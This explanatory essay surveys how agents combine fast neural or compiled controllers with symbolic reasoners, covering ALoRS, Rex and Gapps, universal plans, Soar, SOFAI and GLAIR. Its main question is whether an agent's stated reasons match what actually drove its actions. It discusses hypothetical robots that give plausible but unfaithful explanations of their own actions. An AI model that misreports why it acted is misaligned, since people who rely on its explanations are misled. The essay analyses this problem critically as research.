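# Fast neural action and symbolic reasoning in autonomous agents, and whether the two can be kept consistent

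## Why separate acting from reasoning, and what it would mean for them to agree

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that perceives its surroundings and chooses its own actions, such as a household robot, a game-playing program or a self-driving car. It sometimes has to choose an action within milliseconds, for example when the car in front brakes. Often it also has to answer people's questions, such as "why did you do that?" or "what if the door were shut?" Many designers give these two jobs to separate components. A fast component, today usually a neural network, picks the action, while a slower one reasons with explicit symbols and answers the questions. A clear answer can therefore still misdescribe the action, because a different component chose it, perhaps for other reasons.

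The fast component is a policy, a mapping from what the agent perceives to its next action. A typical neural network computes this mapping by passing sensor readings through layers of weighted sums. It does the same amount of arithmetic for an easy scene as for a hard one, so it responds quickly and after a predictable delay. But the weights are learned in training, and no single weight corresponds to a statement like "dirty glasses need washing". An engineer can feed the network an image of the same room with the door shut and record what it does, but the result applies only to that image and doesn't explain why the network produced that action.

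The slower component works from a knowledge base, a store of explicit facts and rules from which a program derives answers by logical inference. *The Logic of Knowledge Bases* describes how the designers of such a system supply the facts and leave the program to infer the rest, including how to act. Entailment determines what the program may infer. A knowledge base entails a statement if the statement is true whenever everything in the base is true. For example, the textbook chapter *Logical Worlds* notes that x = 0 entails xy = 0 for any value of y.

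A knowledge base can entail facts that nobody wrote down. *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Brachman and Levesque, 2005) gives the example of three blocks in a stack. The top block is green, the bottom one is not, and the colour of the middle one is unknown. These facts entail that a green block sits directly on a non-green one, although no sentence in the knowledge base mentions such a pair. If the middle block is green, it sits on the non-green bottom block. If it is not, the green top block sits on it.

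Brachman and Levesque also compare two short programs that print the colours of things. One has a separate line for each object, so that "grass" leads straight to "green". The other stores the facts that grass is made of vegetation and that vegetation is green, and works out the colour when someone asks. Their output is the same, but only the second program can support the answer "because grass is a form of vegetation", and only the second lets a user correct a general fact once and so correct every answer that depends on it. The first is an example of compilation, which means doing the inference in advance and storing the result in a form a program can use quickly. Brachman and Levesque observe that compiled procedures almost always perform better.

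A knowledge base is worth including in an agent only if it meets two conditions, which Brachman and Levesque take from Brian Smith. Outside observers must be able to read its structures as statements of what the system knows, and those structures must help cause the system's behaviour. A knowledge base that sits beside a neural network easily meets the first condition but may not meet the second. People who hear a fire alarm normally leave the room. Learning that the alarm is only a test makes them stay, but no such information stops them from blinking at a puff of air. If a network alone controls how a robot responds to alarms, adding "this is a test" to the knowledge base changes the robot's answers to questions, but the robot still walks to the door.

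### The ALoRS project and the dirty glass

The French project ALoRS aimed to combine the two components in one agent. *Action, Logical Reasoning and Spiking networks* (Longin, 2021), a project summary for the national research agency ANR, assigned the agent's long-term memory to a neural network and its working memory, reasoning and planning to logic. ANR contributed 370,520 euros. IRIT, the computer science institute in Toulouse that led the project, lists it as running from April 2022 to October 2025.

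IRIT's *Work plan* proposed a spiking neural network of about a billion neurons that would recognise situations and suggest suitable actions. Neurons in such a network communicate by brief pulses, and each one fires when the pulses reaching it add up to a threshold. A separate logic module would hold the agent's beliefs and update them as actions had their effects. The module would check formulas with a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to set a formula's variables to true or false so that the whole formula is true. The document lists tasks, staff and months, but reports no experiments.

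The plan describes an expected difficulty with dirty glasses. The neuron for pouring a drink has a threshold of 2, so it fires when there is an empty glass and water. The neuron for washing the glass has a threshold of 3 and needs the glass, water and dirt. Because the inputs for washing include those for pouring, a dirty glass and water make both neurons fire, and the network proposes two incompatible actions.

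Rewriting the neurons as logical rules does not remove the conflict. Suppose a knowledge base contains "given a glass and water, pour", "given a glass, water and dirt, wash" and "never do both at once". Adding the facts about the dirty glass makes the base contradict itself. No situation makes all its sentences true, so by the definition of entailment it entails every statement. Adding another fact cannot repair it, because entailment is monotonic, which means that new sentences never cancel anything the base already entailed. The pouring rule has to include the exception, "given a glass, water and no dirt, pour", and then the agent may pour only if it knows that the glass is clean, not merely if it has no information about dirt. IRIT found neural networks attractive here because a well-trained one can draw non-monotonic inferences, dropping a default conclusion when a new detail arrives.

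The plan listed three ways to choose between the rival actions and left open which would be best. Choosing at random pours water into the dirty glass about half the time. Taking the action with the highest threshold works in this case, because the washing rule has all the pouring rule's conditions plus one more. But the threshold depends only on the number of conditions. If the rule for throwing a glass away needed only "glass" and "cracked", a pouring rule with "thirsty" as a third condition would outrank it, and the agent would fill a cracked glass. The third option, sorting the candidates and testing them, takes time, which the fast component is meant to save. Whichever method the designers adopt becomes part of why the agent acted. A logic module that holds both rules, but no record of how the agent chose between them, can justify pouring and washing equally well.

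The project's published agent is far smaller than the one in the plan. In *SNN-based online learning of concepts and action laws in an open world*, Grimaud, Longin and Herzig (2024) built a spiking network with 100 neurons for concepts of objects and 400 for concepts of actions. They let the agent explore a simulated grid of boxes, some harmless and some unpleasant. It was fast, taking about 3 milliseconds a step on an ordinary computer, including learning. The network in this version predicts where each of the eight possible moves would lead, but it doesn't propose actions. A decision system uses the predictions to pick a move.

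This grid has a case like the dirty glass. Moving north-east from a harmless box leads to another harmless box, unless a wall is in the way. To make the specific case override the general one, Grimaud and colleagues strengthened the signals from neurons with few outgoing connections by a factor of up to two, so that neurons for specific concepts fire earlier and more often. After 65,536 steps in one room, the network predicted 91.1% of the collisions with walls in that room. In a second room that the agent had never entered, it predicted 92.9% of the harmless outcomes but only 59.6% of the collisions. Grimaud and colleagues attribute the weaker result to competition between general concepts, which they have not yet managed to control.

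The paper leaves explicit reasoning and planning to future work, so its experiments do not test whether a logic module would agree with the agent's moves. But the design shows how such a module could go wrong. At each step, the decision system chooses at random, with equal odds, between taking the move it most confidently predicts to be harmless and exploring by taking a move with the least certain outcome. A module that used only the predictions to explain moves, with reasons such as "I went north because I expected a harmless box", would give the wrong reason on about half the steps.

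### Four kinds of agreement

"Agreement" between the two components can mean at least four things, and an agent may have some of them without the rest.

- Action agreement: the agent takes an action that the symbolic component states or permits.
- Faithfulness: the stated reason is one that produced the action, so that changing it would change the action.
- Shared meaning: a symbol such as "dirty" picks out the same thing for both components and for the person who reads the answer. The link between a symbol and the sensor readings or network activity that it stands for is the symbol's grounding.
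- Timing agreement: the symbolic component describes the situation in which the agent acted, and not an earlier one.

An invented example shows how action agreement differs from faithfulness. A kitchen robot sees 100 scenes, each with an empty glass and some water. Its neural network makes it wash the glass if the glass is dark and pour the water if the glass is light. Its knowledge base contains the rule that a dirty glass needs washing and a clean one is ready for water. Dirty glasses are usually darker, but the kitchen also has two clean tumblers made of smoked glass and two light glasses with a film of dried milk.

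| Glass | Network | Knowledge base | Ordinary scenes | Colour and dirt varied independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark and dirty | wash | wash | 38 | 25 |
| Light and clean | pour | pour | 58 | 25 |
| Dark and clean | wash | pour | 2 | 25 |
| Light and dirty | pour | wash | 2 | 25 |
| Scenes with the same action | | | 96 | 50 |

In the ordinary scenes, the two components agree 96 times out of 100. Each selects washing in 40 scenes, so if they chose at random at that rate, they would agree in about 52 (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52). They agree more often because colour happens to correlate with dirt in the kitchen. If an experimenter prepares 25 glasses of each type, that correlation disappears and agreement falls to 50, the number expected by chance.

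Applying the same intervention to one glass at a time tests whether the robot's explanations are faithful. For the 38 glasses that are both dark and dirty, the robot's answer would be "I washed it because it was dirty". If the experimenter removes the dirt but keeps the glass dark, the network still washes all 38. If the experimenter lightens the glass but leaves the dirt, the network pours into all 38. Darkness therefore caused the washing in every case, and dirt in none. The experimenter has to hold the colour fixed when removing the dirt, because an ordinary rinse also removes the darkness. The network would then switch to pouring, and an observer could wrongly conclude that it had washed the glass because of the dirt.

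Changing one thing at a time can also miss a real cause. If a network washes any glass that is dark or greasy, and a glass is both, removing either property alone doesn't change the action, even though each is enough to cause it. The experimenter has to vary combinations of properties. Nobody has written down a trained network's rule in advance, so the experimenter also can't check the test's result against a known answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis on the quality of explanations, examines how reliable the existing measures of faithfulness are for the step-by-step reasoning that language models write out. Driving models that state a reason and then steer need the same scrutiny.

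How convincing an explanation sounds is poor evidence that it is faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, consider a text generator trained on human explanations and then used to explain a separate model's decisions. This training rewards text that people find plausible, but does not guarantee that the text matches the model's actual process. The paper gives the example of a judge who relies on a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here, because nothing prompts the judge to distrust it.

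### Faithfulness and justification

The kitchen robot's answer about dirt justifies washing the 38 dark and dirty glasses, since dirty glasses need washing. A justification is a sound argument that an action was good or permitted, whether or not that argument caused the choice. The answer fails as an explanation because the robot washed the glasses for being dark, a reason that would explain the choice faithfully but not justify it. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a warning on this point from the researcher Camburu, who defines faithfulness as accuracy about the model's own decision process and distinguishes it from giving correct arguments for the task.

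In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) use a distinction from the philosophy of action between motivating reasons, which move an agent to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. They think the usual methods for explaining an opaque model after the fact are meant to provide motivating reasons but provide normative ones at most. They do not regard this as a disaster, and point out that an appeal judge checks only whether a trial judge's stated reasons are sound and free of legal error, not whether they were the true motives. Doctors also prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully knowing how it works. Babic and colleagues conclude that people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody can explain it. Explanation alone would not be enough for trust anyway, since a rule for allocating donor organs that penalised owners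 of red sports cars would be untrustworthy even if it were fully transparent.

Their argument holds for questions about whether an action was acceptable. If a householder wants to know whether the robot should have washed that glass, it is enough to check whether the glass was dirty. The argument is weaker for questions about what the agent will do next, because it then depends on the word "reliable", and measured reliability depends on the scenes used to test it. The robot scored 96 out of 100 in a kitchen where dark glasses were nearly always dirty. If the cupboard were full of clean smoked tumblers, it would wash every one. The householder could have predicted this from a faithful explanation, but not from thirty-eight sound justifications.

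### What the symbols refer to, and when

The example so far assumes that the symbol "dirty" in the knowledge base refers to dirt. Suppose instead that a programmer connects it to the same darkness signal that drives the network. The two components now agree on all 100 scenes, and the stated reason passes the faithfulness test, provided that "dirty" means whatever sets off the signal. But a person who reads the answer will take "dirty" to refer to dirt, and will be misinformed about the two smoked tumblers and the two milky glasses. Comparing the components with each other cannot expose this fault, because they share it, so someone has to compare the symbol with actual glasses.

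Logic does not protect against badly grounded symbols. Brachman and Levesque explain that a reasoning program has no access to what its users intend the symbols to mean. Entailment guarantees only that the conclusions are true if the sentences in the knowledge base are true on the intended reading. A badly grounded symbol makes the premises false, and valid inference then passes the error on to the answers.

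A symbol can have the right meaning and still be out of date. Suppose the network acts every 20 milliseconds and the knowledge base takes in new facts every 500 milliseconds, so the network acts 25 times between updates. Just after an update, someone swaps the dirty glass for a clean, light one, and the robot pours. If someone asks why at that instant, the program consults a base that still contains the sentence "the glass is dirty", from which it can derive only that the robot should be washing. Each component has worked correctly on the information it had. The ALoRS plan touched on this problem when it suggested attaching time indices to the agent's beliefs so that the base could describe different moments. The program could then look up the facts that held when the robot acted, provided those facts had reached the base. They may not have, because logical inference can take far longer than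 a pass through a network, and the world keeps changing in the meantime.

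## Rex, Soar and SOFAI: three ways to keep logical inference from slowing action

A knowledge base can take an unpredictable time to answer a question, and a faster computer does not fix this. Levesque and Brachman (1985), in *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, argue that the more a logical language can express, the harder it is to reason in it correctly. First-order logic can make statements about "every" object or "some" object, and no program can decide in every case whether one such statement follows from others. Without "every" and "some", a program can decide every case, but all known methods take impractically long on some short ones.

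Levesque and Brachman imagine a robot that must find out whether it is raining, or where its umbrella is, before it can act. If it relied on a general theorem prover, it could get stuck on such a minor question until a person helped it. A time limit would guarantee an answer, but the answer would depend on how far the prover had got as well as on what the knowledge base entails.

Much of the difficulty comes from the facts that an expressive language lets people leave unstated. Suppose a complete list of computer science courses contains csc248 and csc373. A program can find the number of courses by counting the entries. Then suppose we add that csc148 or csc149, or both, are also computer science courses, and that csc373 is the only one with an odd number. The program now has to rule out csc149 and infer csc148 before it can count the three courses. Many such "either-or" statements multiply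 the combinations, and Brachman and Levesque calculate that 30 of them can produce about a billion cases to check.

Adding one operator to a language can make it much slower to query. Levesque and Brachman studied a small language for descriptions such as "a person whose friends are all doctors". A program can decide whether one description covers another in time that grows with the square of their length. When they added an operator for restricting a relation, as in "a person whose male friends are all doctors", the problem became as hard as testing whether one sentence of propositional logic implies another, for which nobody knows a reliably fast method.

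A designer could avoid these delays by working out the right action for every situation in advance and storing it in a table for the agent to look up. But each yes-or-no fact about the situation doubles the number of rows. At one byte per row, a table for 30 facts would fill about a gigabyte, and one for 60 facts would fill more than a billion gigabytes. An agent that reasons in advance therefore needs something more compact than a full table.

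### Rex and Gapps: reasoning before the agent runs

In the 1980s Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling built robot controllers as digital circuits that contained no logical sentences and did no inference while running. They could still describe these circuits as knowing things, because Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986), in *The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties*, defined a machine's knowledge as a correlation between its state and the state of its environment. They called this approach situated automata. Kaelbling and Rosenschein make this definition precise in *Action and Planning in Embedded Agents*, where a variable x in the machine carries the information that p if p is true in every world state in which x has its present value.

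In the kitchen from the previous section, a wire that switches on for dark glasses carries the information "this glass is dirty" only if every dark glass the robot could meet is dirty. A single clean tumbler of smoked glass means the wire doesn't carry that information, even though it would be right about 38 of the 40 dark glasses. The information the wire carries therefore depends on which situations the designer counts as possible. In *What Can Machines Know?*, Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986) found that the properties of this kind of knowledge depend crucially on assumptions about the system. Teleos Research's *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems* reports that Rosenschein's company later extended the theory to uncertain information.

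Designers described these circuits in a programming language called Rex. Two further languages sat on top of it, Ruler for perception and Gapps for action. A Gapps programmer writes down a goal and a set of rules that reduce goals to simpler ones, and the compiler turns them into a circuit. One of Kaelbling and Rosenschein's examples is a robot that has to hold a hammer and a saw at the same time. Its rule amounts to four cases:

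| Situation | What the robot should do |
|---|---|
| It has the hammer | Keep the hammer and get the saw |
| It has the saw but not the hammer | Keep the saw and get the hammer |
| It has neither, and the hammer is closer | Get the hammer |
| It has neither, and the hammer is not closer | Get the saw |

The compiler replaces each entry in the right-hand column with settings for the robot's motors. Suppose other rules reduce "keep the hammer" to closing the left gripper and "get the saw" to steering towards the saw. The first sets only the gripper and the second sets only the wheels, so the compiler can merge them into one action. It attaches the condition "has the hammer" to that action and treats the other cases the same way. Finally, it wires the conditions into a chain of switches that outputs the action for the first true condition. If none is true, the circuit outputs an error signal.

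The rule has to specify the order of the tasks. If a programmer asked for "get the hammer" and "get the saw" together, both goals would determine how the wheels move. If the tools were in different rooms, no single direction would suit both goals, and the compiled program would produce no action.

The circuit has a fixed size, so its response time is also fixed. *Goals as Parallel Program Specifications* (Kaelbling, 1988) reports that the research institute SRI used Rex to program its mobile robot, which updated its internal state many times a second.

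Compiling the rules into a circuit also guarantees action agreement by construction, whereas a trained network has to be proved to obey the rules after training. Kaelbling and Rosenschein proved that whenever a condition in a compiled program is true, the attached action "leads to" the goal. The rule is a faithful reason for the action because the circuit was compiled from it. If the programmer changes the rule to fetch the saw first and recompiles it, the robot fetches the saw first.

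This proof assumes that the programmer's rules are right and that the circuit's conditions match the world. If the "has the hammer" signal switches on when the gripper is holding a spanner, the robot will follow its rules correctly but act as if it had the hammer. The proof also doesn't require a program to contain an action for every situation. For a goal the robot has yet to achieve, "leads to" means only that the action is compatible with reaching the goal eventually, so standing still can qualify if the hammer will still be there later. Kaelbling and Rosenschein wanted to require real progress but found it hard to define progress in a way that would suit every domain.

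When several conditions are true at once, the order of the switches determines which action the robot takes, and the compiler fixes that order arbitrarily. The rules then justify the robot's action but don't explain why it chose that one over the others. Programmers can avoid this by ranking the goals. Kaelbling and Rosenschein describe a robot that must avoid crashing, move a block to another room and, if possible, not bother people. It pushes the block itself until the block is in a corner, where pushing would mean hitting a wall. It then drops the lowest-ranked goal, not bothering people, and asks someone to move the block. Because the ranking produced this behaviour, it also explains why the robot asked for help.

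However, that answer is in the programmer's source file, and the running circuit cannot produce it. Changes to the file do not affect the robot until someone recompiles the file. The circuit also discards information on the way to an action. In another example from Kaelbling and Rosenschein, a hungry agent has a sandwich in the right-hand drawer and an apple in the left-hand one. Once part of the circuit has selected opening the right-hand drawer, the state of that part may be the same whether or not there is an apple. The agent cannot use that state to answer "could you have eaten something else?", so it would need a separate record of what it had perceived.

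### Universal plans and the argument about size

A Gapps programmer writes the rules by hand, but Marcel Schoppers proposed generating them automatically. In *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (1987), he used a planner to construct a single "universal plan" from descriptions of the available actions. The plan gives a response for each situation, so the robot doesn't have to plan again when something unexpected happens. If a baby knocks over a tower of blocks, the robot looks at the new arrangement and takes the action listed for it.

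Matthew Ginsberg thought such plans would be far too large. In *Universal Planning*, he compared the number of possible plans with the number of possible circuits. With *n* yes-or-no sensors, there are 2ⁿ situations. If the robot has *a* separate on-off actions, there are (2ᵃ) to the power 2ⁿ ways to assign actions to situations. But there are at most 16ᵍ(g + n)²ᵍ⁺ᵃ circuits with *g* gates, because each gate can be one of 16 types and each input can come from any gate or sensor. Most plans can have their own circuit only if *g* is large enough for the number of circuits to match the number of plans. For a single action, that takes about 20 million gates with 30 sensors and about 15 billion with 40.

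The calculation assumes that every combination of sensor readings can occur, and it applies to a typical plan among all possible plans, while useful plans may be far from typical. Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, pointed out that the same argument would imply that vision is impossible, since most conceivable functions of an image's pixels also need enormous circuits. Vision works because images have structure, and he expected the same to be true of action.

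To make his point, Chapman took up a problem that Ginsberg had called difficult for universal plans, stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". His program, Blockhead, copied any stack it was shown. Its circuit had only 152 gates and could handle 45 blocks, which have about 10⁵⁶ arrangements. The circuit moved a few markers around the image and received information only about what lay under each one, never a description of the whole scene. For example, to find the bottom of a stack, it moved a marker down until the marker reached the table, then up one block. The same steps work for any number of blocks.

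Blockhead shows that a small circuit can handle a huge number of situations, but the count of 152 gates excludes the visual system, which did much of the processing. In this demonstration, that system read the positions of the blocks directly from the simulator. Ginsberg had already warned that a designer can make any circuit small by giving it sensors that do the hard part, even one that reports "take action 1 now". Blockhead also gained speed by ignoring most of the scene, including details a person might well ask about. For example, it could clear the junk off a block without recording which blocks made up the junk.

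Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, defended his universal plans as trading storage space for time. Schoppers (1994), in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, gave a better estimate of their size. A world of N blocks has roughly Nᴺ states, but he found that the plans grew only in proportion to N³. With nine blocks, Nᴺ is about 387 million and N³ is 729. Variables kept the plans small by letting one rule cover "any block on top of the one I need", where a table would have a row for each block.

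By then the two sides were closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Ginsberg accepted that an agent could prepare for all the reasonably likely situations, and objected only to preparing for every possible one. In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989), he distinguished plans that specify an action for every situation from plans that cover some situations and mainly store the results of earlier planning. An agent using the second kind needs a way to recognise an unfamiliar situation and start reasoning again.

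### What no compiler can guarantee

Jonsson and Bäckström proved in *On the Size of Reactive Plans* that some planning problems have no universal plan that is small, responds quickly and always reaches the goal when it is reachable. "Small" and "quickly" here mean that the plan's size and response time grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The proof relies on a widely held but unproved assumption in complexity theory. The result is still firmer than the one from counting circuits, which cannot show that any particular useful plan is large.

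Their proof encodes a logic puzzle as a planning problem. The puzzle, called 3SAT, is to decide whether a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C" can all be true together. In the planning problem, the agent sets each variable to true or false and then ticks off the clauses that this satisfies. The goal is to have every possible clause ticked, and for n variables there are at most 8n³ of them. Clauses that are not in the puzzle start out ticked, so the agent can reach the goal only if the puzzle has a solution. Since puzzles with n variables differ only in their starting state, one universal plan would have to solve them all. If that plan were small and fast, it would give a quick way to solve every such puzzle. That would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of classes of increasingly hard problems that most researchers believe is infinite.

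The obstacle arises only when a plan must be both small and fast. Jonsson and Bäckström show that a plan of exponential size can respond quickly, and that a small program can always find the right action if it may take exponential time.

The same obstacle arises in compiling a knowledge base. In the 1990s Bart Selman and Henry Kautz studied how to translate knowledge bases into Horn clauses, rules of the form "if A and B, then C" that allow fast inference. Some knowledge bases have no exact translation, so Selman and Kautz used two approximations, one slightly weaker than the original and one slightly stronger. If the weaker version entails a statement, so does the original, and if the stronger version does not entail it, neither does the original. The program has to return to the slow original only when neither test gives an answer.

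They also proved that the best weaker version cannot always be stored in a form that is both small and quick to query, unless all of the puzzles in NP, which includes 3SAT, have small circuits. Suppose a base contains, for every possible clause, the rule "if this clause's switch is on, the clause is true". The base entails that at least one of a puzzle's switches is off exactly when the puzzle has no solution. The same base works for all puzzles with n variables, so a small compiled version that was quick to query could be used to solve them all quickly.

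A neural network that answers in one pass faces a related limit. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed that constant-depth circuits can imitate a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, if it has a fixed number of layers and its numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Deciding what a set of Horn clauses entails may require a long chain of steps, each depending on the one before. If some problems solvable in polynomial time need more than logarithmic memory, which is also unproved, then no such transformer can answer every question about Horn-clause entailment in one pass. This limit does not apply to a model that writes out intermediate steps, because it makes many passes.

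Both are worst-case results about problems of growing size. Given their assumptions, they rule out a general method that makes every knowledge base fast to query while preserving all its answers. They leave open whether a particular robot's rules will compile into a small circuit, or whether a network can learn all the inferences its job requires.

### Soar: saving the results of slow reasoning

Soar stores conclusions as the agent needs them, so its designers do not have to compile everything in advance. John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom developed it in the 1980s as a cognitive architecture, a general design for an intelligent agent. *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2016) lists it among the systems that apply if-then rules to symbols representing known facts.

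Soar acts at once when its rules are enough to select an action. Otherwise, it reaches an impasse and opens a temporary workspace to reason about the problem. Once it has a result, it traces back through the reasoning to find which facts from outside the workspace the result depended on. It then creates a new rule, called a chunk, with those facts as its conditions and the result as its conclusion. The next time those facts hold, the chunk fires immediately, so the impasse does not arise.

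Chunking derives the fast rule from the slow reasoning, so the two should agree. They can disagree if the trace misses something the reasoning depended on. Suppose Soar controls the kitchen robot and has no rule for a clean glass next to some water. In its workspace, one rule records a fault if the glass is dirty, and another selects pouring if no fault is recorded. The glass is clean, so the robot pours. Soar then traces the decision back to the glass and the water, but it cannot trace the absence of a fault record, because no rule created that absence. The chunk therefore becomes "given a glass and water, pour", which also applies when the glass is dirty.

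This chunk is overgeneral. When the robot next sees a dirty glass, the chunk fires and the robot pours. Slow reasoning would have noticed the dirt, but the chunk prevents the impasse that would have triggered that reasoning. If someone asks the robot to explain its action by replaying the original reasoning, it will say it found no fault with the glass, even though it never checked. An engineer can expose the error by deleting the chunk and presenting the same glass again. The robot will then wash it.

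Soar can be set not to learn from reasoning that relied on the absence of a record in the workspace. This prevents the error, but the robot has to repeat the slow reasoning for every clean glass. The designer can instead have the first rule record "clean" or "dirty", so a decision to pour depends on a fact Soar can trace.

Chunks can also slow an agent down. Milind Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom found that some had conditions that took so long to match against the agent's memory that it ran slower after learning them. They proposed restricting what the conditions could express, which is the same trade-off between expressiveness and speed that Levesque and Brachman had described for knowledge bases.

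### SOFAI: deciding when to reason

SOFAI, short for "slow and fast AI", has both kinds of component and a controller that chooses between them. A group led by Francesca Rossi at IBM introduced it in 2021, drawing on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast and slow thinking. A fast solver proposes an answer based on past experience, with a measure of its confidence. The controller assesses the answer using that confidence, the solver's record on earlier problems and the time available. If the answer looks doubtful, the controller estimates whether a better one would justify running the slow solver.

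The group tested this design on planning problems. In one version, the fast solver was a language model trained on example plans, and the slow solver was a conventional symbolic planner. The combination offered a compromise between the language model's speed and the planner's shorter, more dependable plans. A later version coloured graphs, a task in which connected points must have different colours. Its controller returned any broken constraints to a language model for another attempt, and called a symbolic solver only if the model kept failing. This version solved more problems than the symbolic solver alone, and in less time. In SOFAI-LM, published in 2025, the slow solver is also a language model, trained to reason at length.

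How much time such a controller saves depends on how often the fast answer is good enough. Suppose the fast solver takes one second per problem and the slow one takes 20. If 70 of 100 fast answers pass the controller's check, the total is 700 seconds (100 × 1 + 30 × 20), compared with 2,000 for the slow solver alone. If only four pass, the total is 2,020 seconds, slightly longer than using the slow solver alone.

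These figures depend on the check being quick and reliable. For planning it can be, because a program can simulate a proposed plan step by step to test whether it reaches the goal, which is much easier than finding a plan. A confidence score is weaker evidence, because a solver can report high confidence in a bad plan, and the controller would then pass that plan on without consulting the symbolic planner.

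The agent also has to record which solver produced each plan so that it can explain the plan truthfully. If the plan came from the symbolic planner, the planner's search is the reason for the choice. A successful simulation can justify a plan from the language model, but it does not show why the model proposed that plan, so explaining it as the result of a search would be false.

The world can also change while a slow solver is working. Kaelbling and Rosenschein had considered this when they proposed running a planner alongside a Gapps circuit. If the robot has a plan for reaching a room, it takes the first step. If it has none and time is short, it drives in the room's general direction. Otherwise it waits. Meanwhile the planner monitors the facts its plan depends on and starts again if any of them changes. This keeps the robot from following an outdated plan, but if its surroundings change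 quickly enough, the planner may never finish, leaving the robot with only its reflexes.

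## The SNePS robots and HARMONIC: a knowledge base above a fast controller

Some robots have to act and talk at the same time, so their knowledge base and their fast controller both run continuously. From the early 1990s, Stuart Shapiro's group at the University at Buffalo built robots like this around SNePS (Semantic Network Processing System), a program that stores beliefs, rules and plans and draws inferences from them. The group connected SNePS to robot hardware through an architecture named GLAIR (Grounded Layered Architecture with Integrated Reasoning). The knowledge base in a GLAIR robot both answers questions and selects what the robot does, so it meets Brian Smith's condition that stored knowledge should help cause behaviour. It does not control how the robot carries out each act, and its answers about that can be wrong.

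### GLAIR's three levels

*Behavior Based AI, Cognitive Processes, and Emergent Behaviors in Autonomous Agents* (Hexmoor, Lammens and colleagues, 1993) describes GLAIR, which divides work among three levels by speed. Only the top level, the knowledge level, does slow logical reasoning. The middle level, the perceptuo-motor level, recognises objects and runs practised routines, such as reaching for a cup and grasping it. The bottom level, the sensori-actuator level, operates the cameras, wheels and other hardware.

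The two lower levels do no logical inference. In the 1993 version, the perceptuo-motor level used a finite automaton whose transitions led directly from a situation to an action. Some transitions also depended on the current goal or the previous action. All three levels ran in parallel. A lower level could take control when something urgent happened, and the knowledge level could switch off individual reactions.

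Rules could also move down from the knowledge level to the automaton. Hexmoor's group demonstrated this with a video game in which a person and a program flew First World War fighter planes against each other. At first the automaton was empty, so the program reasoned out every move. Each time, it stored the situation and the chosen move as a new transition in the automaton. As the game went on, the automaton chose more of the moves.

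This resembles chunking in Soar, but the stored moves could keep changing. Hexmoor and colleagues describe marking moves that proved unwise and reinforcing those that succeeded. The program's preference for a move then depends partly on how well the move has worked in play, so the rule that originally put it in the automaton no longer fully explains why the program chose it over another.

### How a GLAIR robot links symbols to objects

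One GLAIR robot was a wheeled Nomad 200 with two cameras, working in a room 17 feet square. Shapiro and Ismail (2003), in *Anchoring in a grounded layered architecture with integrated reasoning*, describe how it connected its symbols to the objects there. A yellow cube and a blue cube represented two people, Stu and Bill, while a green ball and three red balls represented other robots.

The vision system described each object by a pair of numbers, one for its colour and one for its shape. The programmers linked, or "aligned", symbols in the knowledge base with these pairs. They aligned the symbol for Bill with the pair (13, 21), meaning blue and cube-shaped. They aligned "blue" with a pair that had only the colour filled in, and "person" with one that had only the shape.

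When someone told the robot to go to Bill, the knowledge level called a routine in the level below. The routine looked up Bill's pair, moved the cameras until a blue cube came into view, and drove towards it. The robot had no stored pair for Robbie, but it could assemble one from its beliefs that Robbie was green and a robot.

An engineer can read each of these links and see how little it contains. This robot links "person" to "cube", so it would report a cardboard box of the right shape as a person.

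The knowledge base had a separate symbol for each of the three red balls, but all three symbols matched the same pair of numbers. After finding one, the robot could report only that it had found a red robot. It would still drive to one particular ball, so its action was more specific than anything the knowledge base could represent. Shapiro and Ismail accept that a robot in this situation may not know which of several identical objects it is looking at.

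### How the robot answers questions about what it is doing

A program can infer that it is still performing an action because it started the action and has done nothing since to stop it. This inference is wrong if something the program has no record of has interrupted the action. GLAIR instead uses registers, which are small memory slots that the perceptuo-motor level fills in and the knowledge level reads.

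In one of Shapiro and Ismail's examples, Stu asks the robot who it has talked to, and it replies that it is talking to him. Stu then tells it to talk to Bill. When Bill asks the same question, the robot answers that it talked to Stu and is now talking to Bill. Between the two answers, the lower level replaced the entry in the speech register. GLAIR also added a belief that the conversation with Stu came first, which is why the robot now describes that conversation in the past tense.

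An entry is added to the register for looking when the robot recognises an object in view, and removed when the object leaves its view. If someone tells the robot to find a robot while it is looking at one called Robbie, it reports that it is looking at Robbie and doesn't search. The same entry produces the answer and prevents the search. The reported reason would therefore pass a faithfulness test, because taking Robbie out of view would make the robot start searching.

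The entry for driving is weaker evidence. The driving routine itself writes "going to Bill" into the register, so the entry shows only that the routine has run. If the wheels were spinning on a wet floor, the robot could still report that it was going to Bill even though it was getting no closer.

A similar problem affects beliefs about results. Shapiro and Bona (2010), in *The GLAIR Cognitive Architecture*, explain that after acting, a GLAIR agent believes all the expected effects have happened. If a block slipped out of its gripper, the agent would believe it was holding the block. Shapiro and Bona call this naive. They had already built some agents that believed only the effects they sensed, but they did this by leaving the expected effects out of the knowledge base.

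GLAIR is better at explaining why it chose an act. SNePS stores each conclusion with the starting beliefs used to derive it, and retracts the conclusion if it drops any of them. Shapiro and Bona describe an agent that fetches the mail from the mailbox if it is at home and from the mailroom if it is at the office. Removing the belief "I am at home" also removes the plan to go to the mailbox, so "because I am at home" is a faithful reason for choosing that plan.

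If several plans apply, however, GLAIR by default picks one pseudorandomly. As in a Gapps circuit with several true conditions, the stored beliefs then justify the chosen plan but don't explain why GLAIR chose it over the others. A designer can replace the random choice with rules, and the agent can then report why it chose a plan.

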